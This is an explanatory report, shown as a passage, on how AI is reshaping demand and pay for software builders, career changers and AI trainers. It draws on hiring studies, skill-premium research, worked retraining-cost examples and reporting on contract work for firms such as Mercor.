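Demand for builders has risen while AI is making them more productive, as would happen if the elasticity were above 1. SIEPR also cites Federal Reserve research finding that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before. But the boom in AI investment could also raise demand for builders, even if cheaper software had no effect. Jobs with AI in the title account for 37 percent of the rise in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and some of them exist because firms are spending heavily on AI products that may not pay off. The job counts are therefore weak evidence about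 the elasticity, although they do rule out a general collapse in demand for developers so far.

### Why employers prefer experienced builders

Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of that year's rise in software postings, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. All other roles, including mid-level ones, accounted for the rest.

The shift away from juniors had begun earlier. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, compared American developer vacancies that asked for up to three years of experience with those that asked for four or more. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior vacancies fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. The fall was still 11 to 13 percent after allowing for the shift away from juniors in other computer and mathematical occupations. Mechanical engineering, where AI can do less of the work, showed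 no clear break.

Employers also required more experience for the same job titles, which made it a little harder for beginners to qualify. The average requirement for a software job rose from 5.30 to 5.64 years between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023, and almost none of the increase came from a change in the mix of job titles.

The speed of the change is a reason for caution about attributing it to AI. In November 2022, AI models wrote code poorly by today's standards, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The comparisons with other occupations make it less likely that a general slump explains the whole change, but software firms had expanded more than most, and beginners are the easiest people to stop hiring.

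Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, study firms rather than occupations. They combine the LinkedIn profiles of some 65 million American workers with job advertisements, and identify firms that advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to bring generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so. Junior employment at those firms started to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters. Senior employment showed no break in its trend. Slower hiring explains most of the fall, as in the payroll data.

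A GenAI integrator is an AI builder, so these firms wanted at least one builder while they hired fewer juniors of every kind. That favours the person who gets the integrator's job, but she may be automating some of her junior colleagues' tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks AI can do became less common in these firms' advertisements for juniors. They found little sign that AI was helping juniors take on work that used to need a senior.

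The drop came surprisingly soon. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have stopped hiring for tasks they expected AI to take over later, so some of the decline could reverse if those expectations were wrong. Firms that hire integrators are also larger than average and may differ in other ways. SIEPR cites a study in which employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted business AI tools, mainly at the firms that spent most per employee. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because total employment can grow at such firms while junior hiring slows.

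A small extension of the formula can reproduce the whole pattern. Suppose each piece of software needs one day of senior work and one day of junior work at the same pay, and AI then does three quarters of the junior's part for free. The human work falls from 2 days to 1.25, and the price falls by 37.5 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about twice as much software. Firms then need about twice as many seniors but only half as many juniors. The total number of builders rises by 26 percent, so a count of all builders would hide how much worse a beginner's chances had become.

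Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest why AI might do more of the junior's part. Juniors bring mostly codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, which models can learn from text. Seniors also have tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. In the payroll data, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. Once they control for education, only the second relationship remains statistically significant.

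Employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Using records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, the researchers separated occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those in which they mostly work through tasks with it. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. Working through tasks with AI was not associated with such a fall, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth.

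### What a career changer can expect

Developer employment is growing among workers aged 41 to 49 in the payroll data, but most developers of that age have many years of experience. The growth is therefore poor evidence about the chances of a 45-year-old paralegal who retrains as a developer. Vacancies that ask for up to three years of experience are a better guide, and those are the ones that became scarcer.

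Specialised AI skills did not reverse this. Westby and colleagues counted developer vacancies that asked for skills such as machine learning or PyTorch, a toolkit for building models. Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior vacancies asking for these skills fell 46 percent, from 1,915 to 1,029. (The paper gives 86 percent because it divides the fall by the 2024 figure.) Senior ones fell only 9 percent, from 4,338 to 3,934. The junior share of these vacancies dropped from 31 to 21 percent, even as AI skills became more common in developer vacancies overall.

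The period includes the worst of the technology slump and ends before coding agents became common, so demand for juniors with AI skills may have recovered since. The skills are also those of people who work on models, which excludes, for example, a paralegal who automates her office with other companies' models. But these numbers provide no evidence that a machine-learning course makes up for a beginner's lack of experience.

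Employers put more weight on problem solving, communication and attention to detail in the junior vacancies that remained. A career changer with fifteen years of office experience may have more of these skills than a recent graduate, which would help if employers recognise it. The measurement is rough, though, because Westby and colleagues extended each skill's trend from the year before ChatGPT and compared it with what happened, and for interpersonal communication the extended trend reached zero.

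Workers who build tools within their present occupation avoid much of this problem. A paralegal who automates contract checks for her own firm does not have to compete for a junior developer's job, and she knows from experience how the firm handles its contracts. None of these studies counts such workers separately. They also cannot show that building tools protects these workers, since experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have mostly kept their jobs whether or not they build anything.

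### How much of a builder's work AI already does

Companies that make AI models are the best place to see how much of builders' own work AI can do, because their staff have the strongest models and use them most. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that when its staff gave AI agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

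Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25 percent of the time at writing inference code, which runs a finished model for users.

Even with a success rate of 46 percent, AI agents save a researcher less than 46 percent of her time, because she has to check every result to find the failures. Suppose she gives agents 100 tasks that would each take her three hours. Checking takes half an hour per task, or 50 hours in total, and doing the 54 failed tasks herself takes 162 hours. She spends 212 hours instead of 300, so her output per hour rises by about 42 percent. If the AI were free, the formula would give 16 percent fewer such researchers at an elasticity of 0.5 and 19 percent more at an elasticity of 1.5.

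The real gain could be smaller or larger. Staff choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep many of the hardest. Longer tasks also need more supervision. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's data up to August 2026 showed that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The success rates also left out cases with uncertain outcomes. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

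AI is also speeding up model development at Anthropic. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers' work.

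METR's estimate of the pace of progress does not show whether Anthropic needs fewer people. A laboratory that gets more out of each researcher may want more of them, as Todd argues. But few displaced office workers will work at such a laboratory. Most would build small applications and automations, which are usually simpler than inference code for a leading model and easier for an agent to write. The 25 percent success rate therefore gives beginners little reassurance.

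### Whether choosing and checking will stay with people

Many builders expect to spend less time writing code and more time deciding what to make and checking what AI produces. Some evidence from OpenAI supports this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing a research direction to communicating the findings. Use of agents grew across phases of the research between January and August 2026, but agents rarely did high-level planning.

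Cheaper code does not necessarily lead to better ideas either. A reader who commented on Kwa's argument could test more product ideas, and test them faster, but found good ones about as often as before. If good ideas are the bottleneck, the people who have them become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Westby and colleagues make the related point that senior developers spend much of their time in meetings, seeking information and helping co-workers, and a code-writing model does not directly replace any of this work.

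This would protect people who are already good at choosing and checking, but it could make the occupation harder to enter. Developers have traditionally learned to judge code by writing a lot of it as juniors. If firms stop hiring juniors, they save money now, but career changers would have fewer places to learn and firms may run short of seniors in ten years. Experienced builders would gain from that shortage.

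Supervising AI agents also takes fewer people per unit of software than writing the code by hand. If a builder who used to write code now directs ten agents and produces ten times as much, and prices fall in proportion, a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 would leave work for only about a third as many builders. The number of builders would hold steady only if customers wanted ten times as much software at the lower price.

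Some kinds of checking are already among the tasks AI does best. OpenAI's agents had their 79 percent success rate in monitoring training runs, which involves watching for signs that something has gone wrong. Agents have also taken over some of the troubleshooting that OpenAI's internal support teams used to do. Checking for known faults seems easier to automate than judging whether a tool does what its users need.

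The strongest evidence that choosing what to do can also be automated comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), which compared Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model and the experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill made no difference. The model used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

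Eight tasks are a small sample, and a trend of less than a year may not continue. The tasks also came ready-made, so the comparison did not test how well anyone decides which problems are worth solving for a particular office or customer. That decision depends on knowing the people involved, which gives an experienced paralegal an advantage over a newly trained developer. But choosing good experiments is one of a researcher's most advanced skills, and someone who starts retraining now would need years to learn it.

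## How long an advantage in skill lasts

The extra pay for a new technical skill usually shrinks over years rather than months. In American data on earlier technologies, it fell by roughly 1 to 7 percent a year. At that rate, the extra pay covers the cost of a short course many times over, but it can take a decade to cover the cost of a long one. Familiarity with a particular tool can lose its value much faster.

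An advantage in skill can end when companies abandon the technology, other people learn the skill, or better tools make it unnecessary. In the first case the work disappears. In the other two the work may remain, but it pays less because more people can do it.

### When companies abandon a technology

Flash was a set of tools from the software company Adobe for making online games, animations and advertisements. In April 2010, Steve Jobs announced that Apple would not support it on the iPhone or iPad. In *The Death of a Technical Skill*, Horton and Tambe (2020) studied the effects on a large online marketplace for freelancers. Learning Flash took months or years, even for experienced programmers, so specialists stood to lose the benefit of a lot of work.

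Job openings that asked for Flash fell by more than 80 percent between 2010 and 2015. Yet average hourly pay hardly changed, and each opening attracted about as many applicants as before. The number of active Flash developers fell even faster than the total hours of Flash work, and those who remained went from about 40 hours of Flash work a month to nearly 60.

Pay held up because developers left, and newcomers stayed away, about as quickly as the work disappeared. Part of the reward for any project is experience that helps a developer get later work, and Flash projects no longer offered that. A simplified version of Horton and Tambe's model shows how this can even raise pay. Suppose experienced developers in other technologies earn $50 an hour, and beginners in any technology earn 80 percent of its experienced rate. A newcomer who avoids Flash earns $40 an hour at first and $50 later. One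 who chooses Flash earns only $40 later, because he has to start again as a beginner when Flash disappears. He needs $50 an hour now to make up the difference, so the experienced rate for Flash has to rise to $62.50.

If demand falls so far that employers need no newcomers, the rate can drop. But it cannot stay below $40 for long, because experienced Flash developers could then earn more as beginners elsewhere.

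The developers' hourly pay was stable, but they lost work. Horton and Tambe compared about 1,400 of them with similar freelancers who had never worked with Flash. The Flash developers worked about 10 percent fewer hours after the announcement, and the estimated drop for someone who had worked only with Flash was about 20 percent. The most specialised developers also had to apply for more jobs.

Younger developers adapted best. Pay and hours held steady or rose slightly for the third who had left school most recently, but fell for the oldest third. Developers who already knew HTML5, the main successor to Flash, worked more hours than other Flash developers, and those who knew the programming languages C++ or Java earned more per hour. Developers whose other skills were mostly in Adobe products lost hours. Experience with Flash still raised pay on other projects, by about two thirds as much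 as experience with other technologies did.

In 2017, Horton and Tambe surveyed 186 former Flash developers who were still on the marketplace. Most had learned new skills, mainly on paid projects, and they rated classrooms as the least useful way to learn. They reported bidding, on average, about 40 percent below the market rate when a skill was new to them, so even those who adapted accepted lower pay at first.

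Freelancers on short projects can change direction more easily than most employees, and Flash developers had many related technologies to choose from. A paralegal who builds all her automations with one company's product faces a similar risk if the company drops it, and she cannot bid for a different project as a freelancer can. But she can still do legal work, so she is less exposed than a full-time specialist.

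### How quickly technical premiums fade

The skills that employers want in technical jobs change quickly, though few technologies collapse as Flash did. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. It counted a skill as new if it was absent in 2007 or had become 20 times more common since. In 2019, 47 percent of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 percent in law, education and social services. Technical employers asked experienced applicants for new skills as often as they asked beginners.

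Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45 percent more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33 percent more by age 50. The advantage shrank much faster for people who worked in computing or engineering with a degree in another subject, falling from nearly 40 percent to 20 percent within a decade. They are the study's closest match to an office worker who becomes a developer, although most of them probably entered the field young.

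Deming and Noray explain the decline by weighing what workers learn against how quickly their skills become obsolete. In their model, a worker's pay after *n* years is *w* × (*H* + *na*) × (1 − *d*)^*n*, where *w* is the rate of pay in her career, *H* is what she learned in school, *a* is what she learns each year, and *d* is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose two careers offer the same learning, but one starts with 40 percent higher pay and has a *d* of 5 percent instead of 3.5 percent. After ten years, it pays 1.4 × (0.95/0.965)^10, or about 1.20, times as much as the other, so the difference of 1.5 percentage points in *d* has halved the premium.

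These figures compare people of different ages between 2009 and 2017, so they do not follow anyone through a career. The share of computer science and engineering graduates working in those fields also fell from 59 percent at age 26 to 41 percent at age 50, mostly because people moved into management. If the most successful tend to leave, the premium among those who stay will seem to shrink faster than it does for any one person. The fall from 45 to 33 percent avoids this problem because it includes graduates in every kind of job.

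The premium for people with other degrees shrank by about 7 percent of its value a year, and the premium for computer science and engineering graduates shrank by a little over 1 percent. Both figures are rough calculations from the start and end points.

### When other people learn the skill

A skill that few people have can bring high pay until others learn it. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) studied this using job titles that were new to the United States Census Bureau's list of occupations. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), compares pay for these jobs in 2011–2023 with pay in occupations that existed before 1970. Titles linked to new technology and added between 2000 and 2018 paid about 9 percent more. Those added between 1980 and 2000 paid about 3.5 percent more,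 and those added in the 1970s paid almost nothing extra.

If the typical job title in the newest group dates from 2009 and the typical one in the middle group from 1990, the premium shrank by about 5 percent of its value a year. This assumes that pay in the newer jobs will follow the same path as pay in the older ones, which were different jobs and may never have paid as much.

Autor and colleagues attribute the decline to the spread of expertise. The pay figures alone cannot show whether more people learned the skills or the work became easier, and both probably happened. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) emphasises that technologies become more standardised with age. The researchers traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. When a technology was new, 57 percent of the jobs associated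 with it required a degree, compared with 34 percent after 80 years.

The number of jobs associated with a technology peaked about 35 years after its introduction, according to NBER. Demand for people who work with AI could therefore grow for decades after the first builders lose most of their pay advantage.

AI skills may spread faster than skills in earlier technologies did, since anyone with a computer can practise them. AI-related terms appeared in 4.2 percent of American job postings in December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. The share was nearly 45 percent in data and analytics, about 15 percent in marketing and 9 percent in human resources. In data jobs, at least, employers already ask for AI skills so often that having them doesn't set many applicants apart.

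### When tools make the skill unnecessary

Better tools can let people do work they never learned to do. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification. In their model of the American labour market, a worker's output on a task depends on how well her skills match what the task requires. AI can speed up the task, take it over, or lower its requirements. Once people can automate office tasks by giving plain instructions, a paralegal who cannot program can compete for that work, and a programmer's skill earns a smaller premium.

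In the model's middle scenario for AI progress, the ratio of high to low pay falls by 24 percent, mainly because work becomes simpler. Relative pay often falls most in the occupations that gain the most workers, because easier work attracts more competition. Employers could therefore keep hiring people to build AI tools while the extra pay for that skill disappears.

Althoff and Reichardt's model predicts that verbal skills will lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills will keep much of theirs. Engineering is among the degree subjects that gain in the model, and law is among those that lose. That would favour people who work on AI models over people who build automations by describing what they want. The predictions rest on language models' ratings of how far AI could simplify each task, and on estimates of the value of skills from the careers of Americans who were 14 to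 22 years old in 1979.

Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for an AI model, is a skill that recently stopped being scarce. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* puts prompt engineers' salaries at up to $200,000 at the height of the excitement. Two years later, Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in 31 countries about which new roles their companies were considering, and prompt engineer came second from last. OODA Loop quotes Malcolm Frank, who runs TalentGenius, as saying that prompting has "turned from a job into a task very, very quickly". He said this was because people in almost every role had learned to do it and AI could now help write the prompts.

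There is too little data on prompt engineering jobs to measure a collapse. TechSpot cites Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed Hiring Lab, who found that employers rarely advertised prompt engineering as a separate job and usually made it part of other roles. Programmez!'s *Prompt Engineer fait de la résistance* (2026) reports that prompt engineer still appears as a job title in a survey of AI jobs by the French recruiter Silkhom.

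Data from Workday, a maker of HR software, suggest that the same is happening to simple AI skills in general. According to Walla's *כולם למדו לכתוב פרומפטים. עכשיו המעסיקים כבר רוצים משהו אחר* (2026), demand for basic AI skills in job advertisements fell by 25 percent within months, while demand for deeper ability rose. Employers may have stopped listing basic skills that they still want. Either way, a worker with only those skills stands out less than before.

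### Whether early adopters keep their advantage

Piper doubts that learning AI early protects anyone for long. She was responding to executives such as Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI and expects the people who engage with AI now to do best. Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news company Axios, warned his staff that failing to experiment aggressively was career suicide. Piper replies that AI tools change so quickly that an early adopter's advantage "vanishes as fast as it accrues". She thinks it will matter little whether someone started with Claude in 2025 or 2026, and that people who fear for their future should turn to politics instead.

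One reply is that judgement, knowledge of a field and the habit of learning outlast any one tool. For example, the paralegal's experience of writing down her colleagues' unwritten rules would help her with any later product.

Evidence from earlier technologies is more favorable to early adopters than Piper is. A worker whose premium shrinks by 5 or even 7 percent a year still has most of it after five years. Some of the benefit also lasts after the work stops being new. Autor and colleagues linked census records across the 1940s and found that people who had worked in new occupations went on to earn more than others, even after accounting for their earlier pay and whether they were still in new work.

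But many of those skills took years to learn, unlike prompting. Rapid change can also favour newcomers over the people who learned the previous skills early. Deming and Noray found that technical workers aged 23 to 26 earned about the same as older ones in the mid-1970s, other things being equal. In the mid-1980s, as personal computers spread, the younger group earned 24 percent more. By the mid-1990s, when skills were changing more slowly, the gap had fallen to 8 percent.

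The Flash developers' experience is good evidence for the habit of learning. Most of them moved to other technologies, though often for lower pay, and the oldest did worst. The evidence on judgement is weaker. Computer science and engineering graduates who work outside technical jobs have a pay advantage that grows with age, as one would expect if they had learned something more lasting than particular tools. But they may also be abler than other graduates.

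Knowledge of a field is the least certain of the three to last, at least for a paralegal, because Althoff and Reichardt expect the skills that go with a law degree to lose value. Their model does not cover knowledge of how a particular firm handles its contracts, which is harder for a newcomer or a general-purpose AI model to acquire.

Piper is therefore probably right about familiarity with a tool, which is most of what an AI user gains by starting early. Her objection applies less to AI builders who learn skills that take longer to pick up. None of these studies has followed AI builders long enough to show how fast their premium is fading.

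### When learning to build repays its cost

Suppose an office worker who earns $80,000 a year takes six months off for a $15,000 course. She gives up $40,000 in pay, so the total cost is $55,000. She then finds a job that pays 9 percent more, the premium for developer skills in Koll and colleagues' main estimate. She earns an extra $7,200 in the first year.

| Yearly shrinkage of the premium | Extra pay over ten years | When it covers the $55,000 |
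|---|---|---|
| None | $72,000 | Eighth year |
| 5 percent | About $57,800 | Tenth year |
| 7 percent | About $53,100 | Eleventh year |
| 20 percent | About $32,100 | Never |

If the premium shrinks by 20 percent a year, the extra pay is $7,200, then $5,760, then $4,608, and so on. The total never exceeds $7,200/0.20, or $36,000, however long she works. By the same formula, she never recovers the $55,000 if the premium shrinks by more than about 13 percent a year.

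The earlier technologies suggest that the premium shrinks by closer to 5 percent a year than 20, but even then the margin is small. Borrowing the $55,000 at 3 percent interest would delay the break-even point from the tenth year to the twelfth, and a worker in her mid-fifties might retire before then. If the premium starts at 3 percent of her salary (about $2,400) instead of 9 percent and shrinks by 5 percent a year, it never adds up to more than $48,000, which is less than the $55,000 borrowed.

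A $2,000 course that she takes in the evenings while she keeps her job is much less risky. A 9 percent raise covers it in the fourth month, and a 3 percent raise covers it in the tenth, so it hardly matters if the skill goes out of date quickly. But she recovers the $2,000 only if she gets a raise, either from her current employer or by moving to another.

For someone already out of work, the cost of the course depends on how soon she could have found a job without it. If she would have spent the next six months searching anyway, the course costs her only the $15,000 in fees, which the same $7,200 premium covers in the third year, even if it shrinks by 20 percent a year. If she could have started an $80,000 job after one month, the course also costs her five months' pay, or about $48,300 in total.

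The gain is different too, because she has no current salary to raise by 9 percent. Her pay after the course should be compared with what she would have earned in the job she would otherwise have found, which may pay less than her old one. If the course helps her find work three months sooner, she gains $20,000 at her old salary, more than the premium would bring in over two years. She loses the same amount if her search after the course takes three months longer because employers want experienced builders. Her chances of being hired therefore matter more than the premium. She also has to live on savings or benefits in the meantime, so she may be unable to afford a course that would eventually pay for itself.

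## Who keeps the money that a tool makes or saves

Most of the money from a useful tool goes to whoever owns it, and a tool that an employee makes at work usually belongs to the employer. In the best American study of inventions, workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar, and most of that went to senior, well-paid and hard-to-replace staff. Contractors who train AI models can earn high hourly rates, but their clients can end the work with little notice.

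### Why the maker does not automatically get the gain

Suppose the paralegal's contract automation saves her firm $40,000 a year. Before she builds it, the firm needs her to get the saving, so she could in principle ask for a large part of it. Once the automation runs, the firm keeps it whether or not she stays. If breakdowns would cost $10,000 a year without her, the firm has no financial reason to pay her more than $10,000 a year extra to stay. If a colleague with an AI coding tool could maintain the automation just as well, the firm doesn't need to pay her anything extra.

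The firm may not keep the $40,000 either. If its rivals build similar automations, it will have to pass much of the saving on to clients. A firm that bills by the hour loses the income from the saved hours at once, unless it has other work to fill them.

Under American copyright law, an employer generally owns the software that employees write as part of their jobs. European Union law has a similar default rule for computer programs. The paralegal may own a tool she makes at home for a purpose unrelated to her duties, but many employment contracts extend the employer's rights. If she resigns, she keeps her skills but can't take a tool that her employer owns.

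Her position differs from that of other people who help to build AI tools:

| Worker | Who owns the tool | What she can bargain with once it runs | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who automates her team's work | Her employer | Knowledge of the tool, offers from other firms | Mostly the employer |
| Engineer with shares | The company, of which she owns a small part | The same, plus the shares she has already earned | Investors, and the engineer if she accepted lower pay |
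| Founder | Her company | Control of the company | The founder and any investors |
| AI trainer on contract | The client | Expertise that the model still lacks | The client pays for failed work, but the trainer can lose her income at any time |

The employee still gets her salary if the automation fails, but if it succeeds, her firm may need a smaller team and may not keep her on it.

Shares can give an engineer part of the gain in exchange for a lower salary. Suppose she accepts $20,000 a year less for four years, in return for shares that amount to 0.3 percent of a start-up when its owners sell it. If it sells for $100 million, she receives $300,000 before tax. If it sells for $30 million and investors have a right to the first $40 million, she gets nothing. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the $100 million sale would need a probability of about 27 percent for the shares to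 make up, on average, for the $80,000 in lost salary. Engineers also usually earn their shares in stages, so one who loses her job in the second year forfeits the shares she hasn't yet earned.

Some displaced workers now start their own companies, which gives them the strongest claim to the money their tools make and the most to lose. A founder has no employer who can take the tool away, but she may go years without a normal salary. If her product runs on another company's model, that company can raise its prices or add the same feature to its own product.

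### How firms share the gains from an invention

To find out what workers receive, researchers need to compare firms that differ only in whether an invention paid off. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) came close to this. It linked American patent applications from roughly 2001 to 2011 with the tax records of firms and workers, and compared firms whose first patent application the patent office initially allowed with firms in the same technical field and year whose first application it initially rejected. The two groups had followed similar paths before the decision, and the firms' characteristics did little to predict the outcome, so the patents probably caused the differences that followed.

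Most patents are worth little, so the researchers predicted each application's value from the stock market's reaction to patents granted to listed companies. For the four fifths of applications with the lowest predicted value, an initial approval had no detectable effect on the firm or its workers' pay.

For the top fifth, approval raised the firm's surplus (wages plus profits before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee per year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, or about 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus, but the gains varied widely between workers.

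| Group | Change in yearly pay after a valuable patent |
|---|---|
| All employees | +$3,700 |
| Inventors | +$16,900 |
| Employees who were not inventors | +$2,200 |
| Staff since the year of the application | +$7,800 |
| Best-paid quarter of the firm | +$8,100 |
| Other three quarters | No detectable change |
| New hires | No detectable change |
| Employees who left | No detectable change |

Men's pay rose by about $5,900, while women's did not change. Company officers, mostly senior managers, gained enough to account for the whole average increase. For each extra dollar of surplus per employee, pay rose by 61 cents for people who had been at the company since the application, or 48 cents excluding inventors.

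Inventors did well compared with their colleagues, but they received a small part of what their inventions brought in. The median firm in the study had 17 employees, so at $12,400 per employee, a valuable patent would bring it about $211,000 a year. An inventor's extra $16,900 is 8 percent of that, while the owners would keep roughly $150,000.

Kline and colleagues think firms share the gain with established staff because losing them is expensive. They estimate that replacing one costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year, and that the worker receives roughly 73 percent of her replacement cost as extra pay. Both figures depend on their model and on imprecise estimates. If the 73 percent figure applied to the paralegal and replacing her would cost $20,000, she could expect to earn about $14,600 more than a newcomer. If she then wrote a manual so clear that replacing her would cost only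 $5,000, her extra pay would fall to $3,650.

Someone who automates an office probably gets a smaller share than 30 cents in the dollar. A patent protects the extra profit by stopping competitors from copying the invention, but rival firms can usually build a similar automation. Firms with valuable patents also grew by about 22 percent and needed to keep experienced people as they grew, whereas a firm that uses a tool to cut costs may be trying to shrink.

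When the researchers counted payments to contractors as well as wages, the average gain per worker fell from $3,700 to $2,800, which suggests that contractors' pay rose less than employees' wages, if it rose at all.

### When firms move up the value chain without their workers

Some people advise workers to "move up the value chain," a phrase that researchers mostly apply to firms and countries. A clothing factory moves up when it starts designing its own garments instead of sewing from a foreign brand's patterns. Researchers have long asked whether the factory's workers gain as well.

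Barrientos, Gereffi and Rossi (2010), in *Economic and Social Upgrading in Global Production Networks*, reviewed case studies and found that workers can gain from such a move but often do not. The improvements went mainly to regular employees. Suppliers pressed to deliver both high quality and low prices tended to use permanent staff to maintain quality and temporary or contract workers to keep costs down, sometimes with both groups doing the same tasks side by side.

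Broader data are more encouraging. *Economic and Social Upgrading Dynamics in Global Manufacturing Value Chains* (Bernhardt and Pollak, 2015) covers clothing, wooden furniture, cars and mobile phones in more than 30 countries each, mostly between 2000 and 2012. It counts a country's industry as moving up if it gained world market share while the price of its exports rose faster than average. Employment and real wages both rose in about two thirds of those cases, and both fell in only one, the German furniture industry. *Economic and social upgrading in global value chains* (Bernhardt and Milberg, 2011) covers horticulture, clothing, tourism and mobile phones. In that study, industries often moved up without such gains for workers, but outside tourism, workers rarely gained unless their industry moved up.

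Workers can also earn more while their share of the money shrinks. Labour's share of an industry's income equals the average real wage divided by output per worker. If output per worker rises by 10 percent and wages rise by 4 percent, workers are better off, but their share falls by about 5.5 percent of its former level. *Global Value Chain Participation and the Labour Share* (Guschanski and Onaran, 2023) found that closer integration with rich countries' production reduced labour's share in seven emerging economies between 1995 and 2014. Medium-skilled workers lost the most, while higher union membership raised labour's share. *The Impact of Firms' GVC Participation on Wages* (Urata and Baek, 2025) found that Japanese firms in global value chains paid higher wages. This is compatible with the first finding, which is about labour's share rather than the level of pay.

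These studies mostly concern factories, and a law firm in Ohio faces different pressures. But *Labour, social upgrading and indecent work in global value chains* (Marslev and Staritz, 2025) offers an explanation that applies to offices too: workers' gains depend on how much of the value their firm captures and how much power they have to claim part of it. A small legal software company that pays most of its revenue to the owner of a model has little to share with its engineers, however well they bargain.

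### AI trainers, the hardest case

AI trainers work more closely with the models than any paralegal who automates her office. If working closely with the models were enough to protect workers, trainers should be among the safest.

The best-known company in the business is Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment service. About 30,000 lawyers, doctors, consultants and other professionals worked for it as hourly contractors in early 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

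Developers need these people because most professional work has no automatic test. A computer can check whether code runs, but not whether a legal memo is good. A lawyer therefore writes a realistic request, an ideal answer and a detailed scoring guide, called a rubric. The developer can then score a model's attempts against the rubric and train it towards higher scores. The rubric contains some of what the lawyer knows, and the developer can reuse it without paying her again.

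Training AI models can pay very well. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Outsource Accelerator gives rates of $250 for dermatologists and $150 for poets. One contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never make as much money again.

For people who have lost their jobs, the income from training AI matters more than the paradox of doing so. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) retells interviews from the Wall Street Journal. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a motoring journalist laid off in 2024, critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor and says AI would go on without him. He works 20 to 30 hours a week, according to Outsource Accelerator. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who trains models to supplement her income, said the work had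 taught her the limitations of AI.

A contractor's earnings depend on hours as well as the hourly rate. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen, which Business Insider reported had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Mercor soon offered contractors similar work on a project called Nova at $16 an hour, down from $21. Someone who had worked 20 hours a week on Musen would need to work more than 26 on Nova to earn the same.

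Mercor said Nova offered "steadier task volumes" and let people work more hours, according to AI Productivity. Several contractors had recently heard that Musen would last until the end of the year. A Mercor spokesperson called the information inaccurate but did not say which details were wrong, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Futurism reports that one worker who took the lower rate said colleagues had wanted to boycott the new project but could not afford to.

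Better-paid trainers have had similar experiences. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza, describes a content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to ChatGPT. She enjoyed the work at Mercor and said it felt like a real job. Two days after she started, the project paused, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the pay for the deposit on a flat. The next offer came on a Sunday evening and gave her 45 minutes between signing the contract and the first meeting.

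The screenwriter Ruth Fowler lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, according to Longreads. In *I Work in Hollywood*, Fowler describes one that was meant to provide 20 hours a week for two months. It provided 10 hours a week for two weeks and then ended one morning without notice. Even at $400 an hour, the 20 hours it provided come to only $8,000.

Mercor says that contractors choose when and how much to work, and that it gives them as much notice as possible when projects change. This flexibility benefits a practising lawyer who wants extra income in the evenings, but it is much less useful to someone with no other job, who cannot choose to work when there are no tasks.

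Projects may also end because the model needs no more training. Longreads, summarising Dzieza's investigation, expects any gig to last only until machines can imitate the task. This is plausible, but the published cases do not prove it. Mercor blamed the end of Musen on "project scope changes", and clients can also drop a project because their budget or priorities change.

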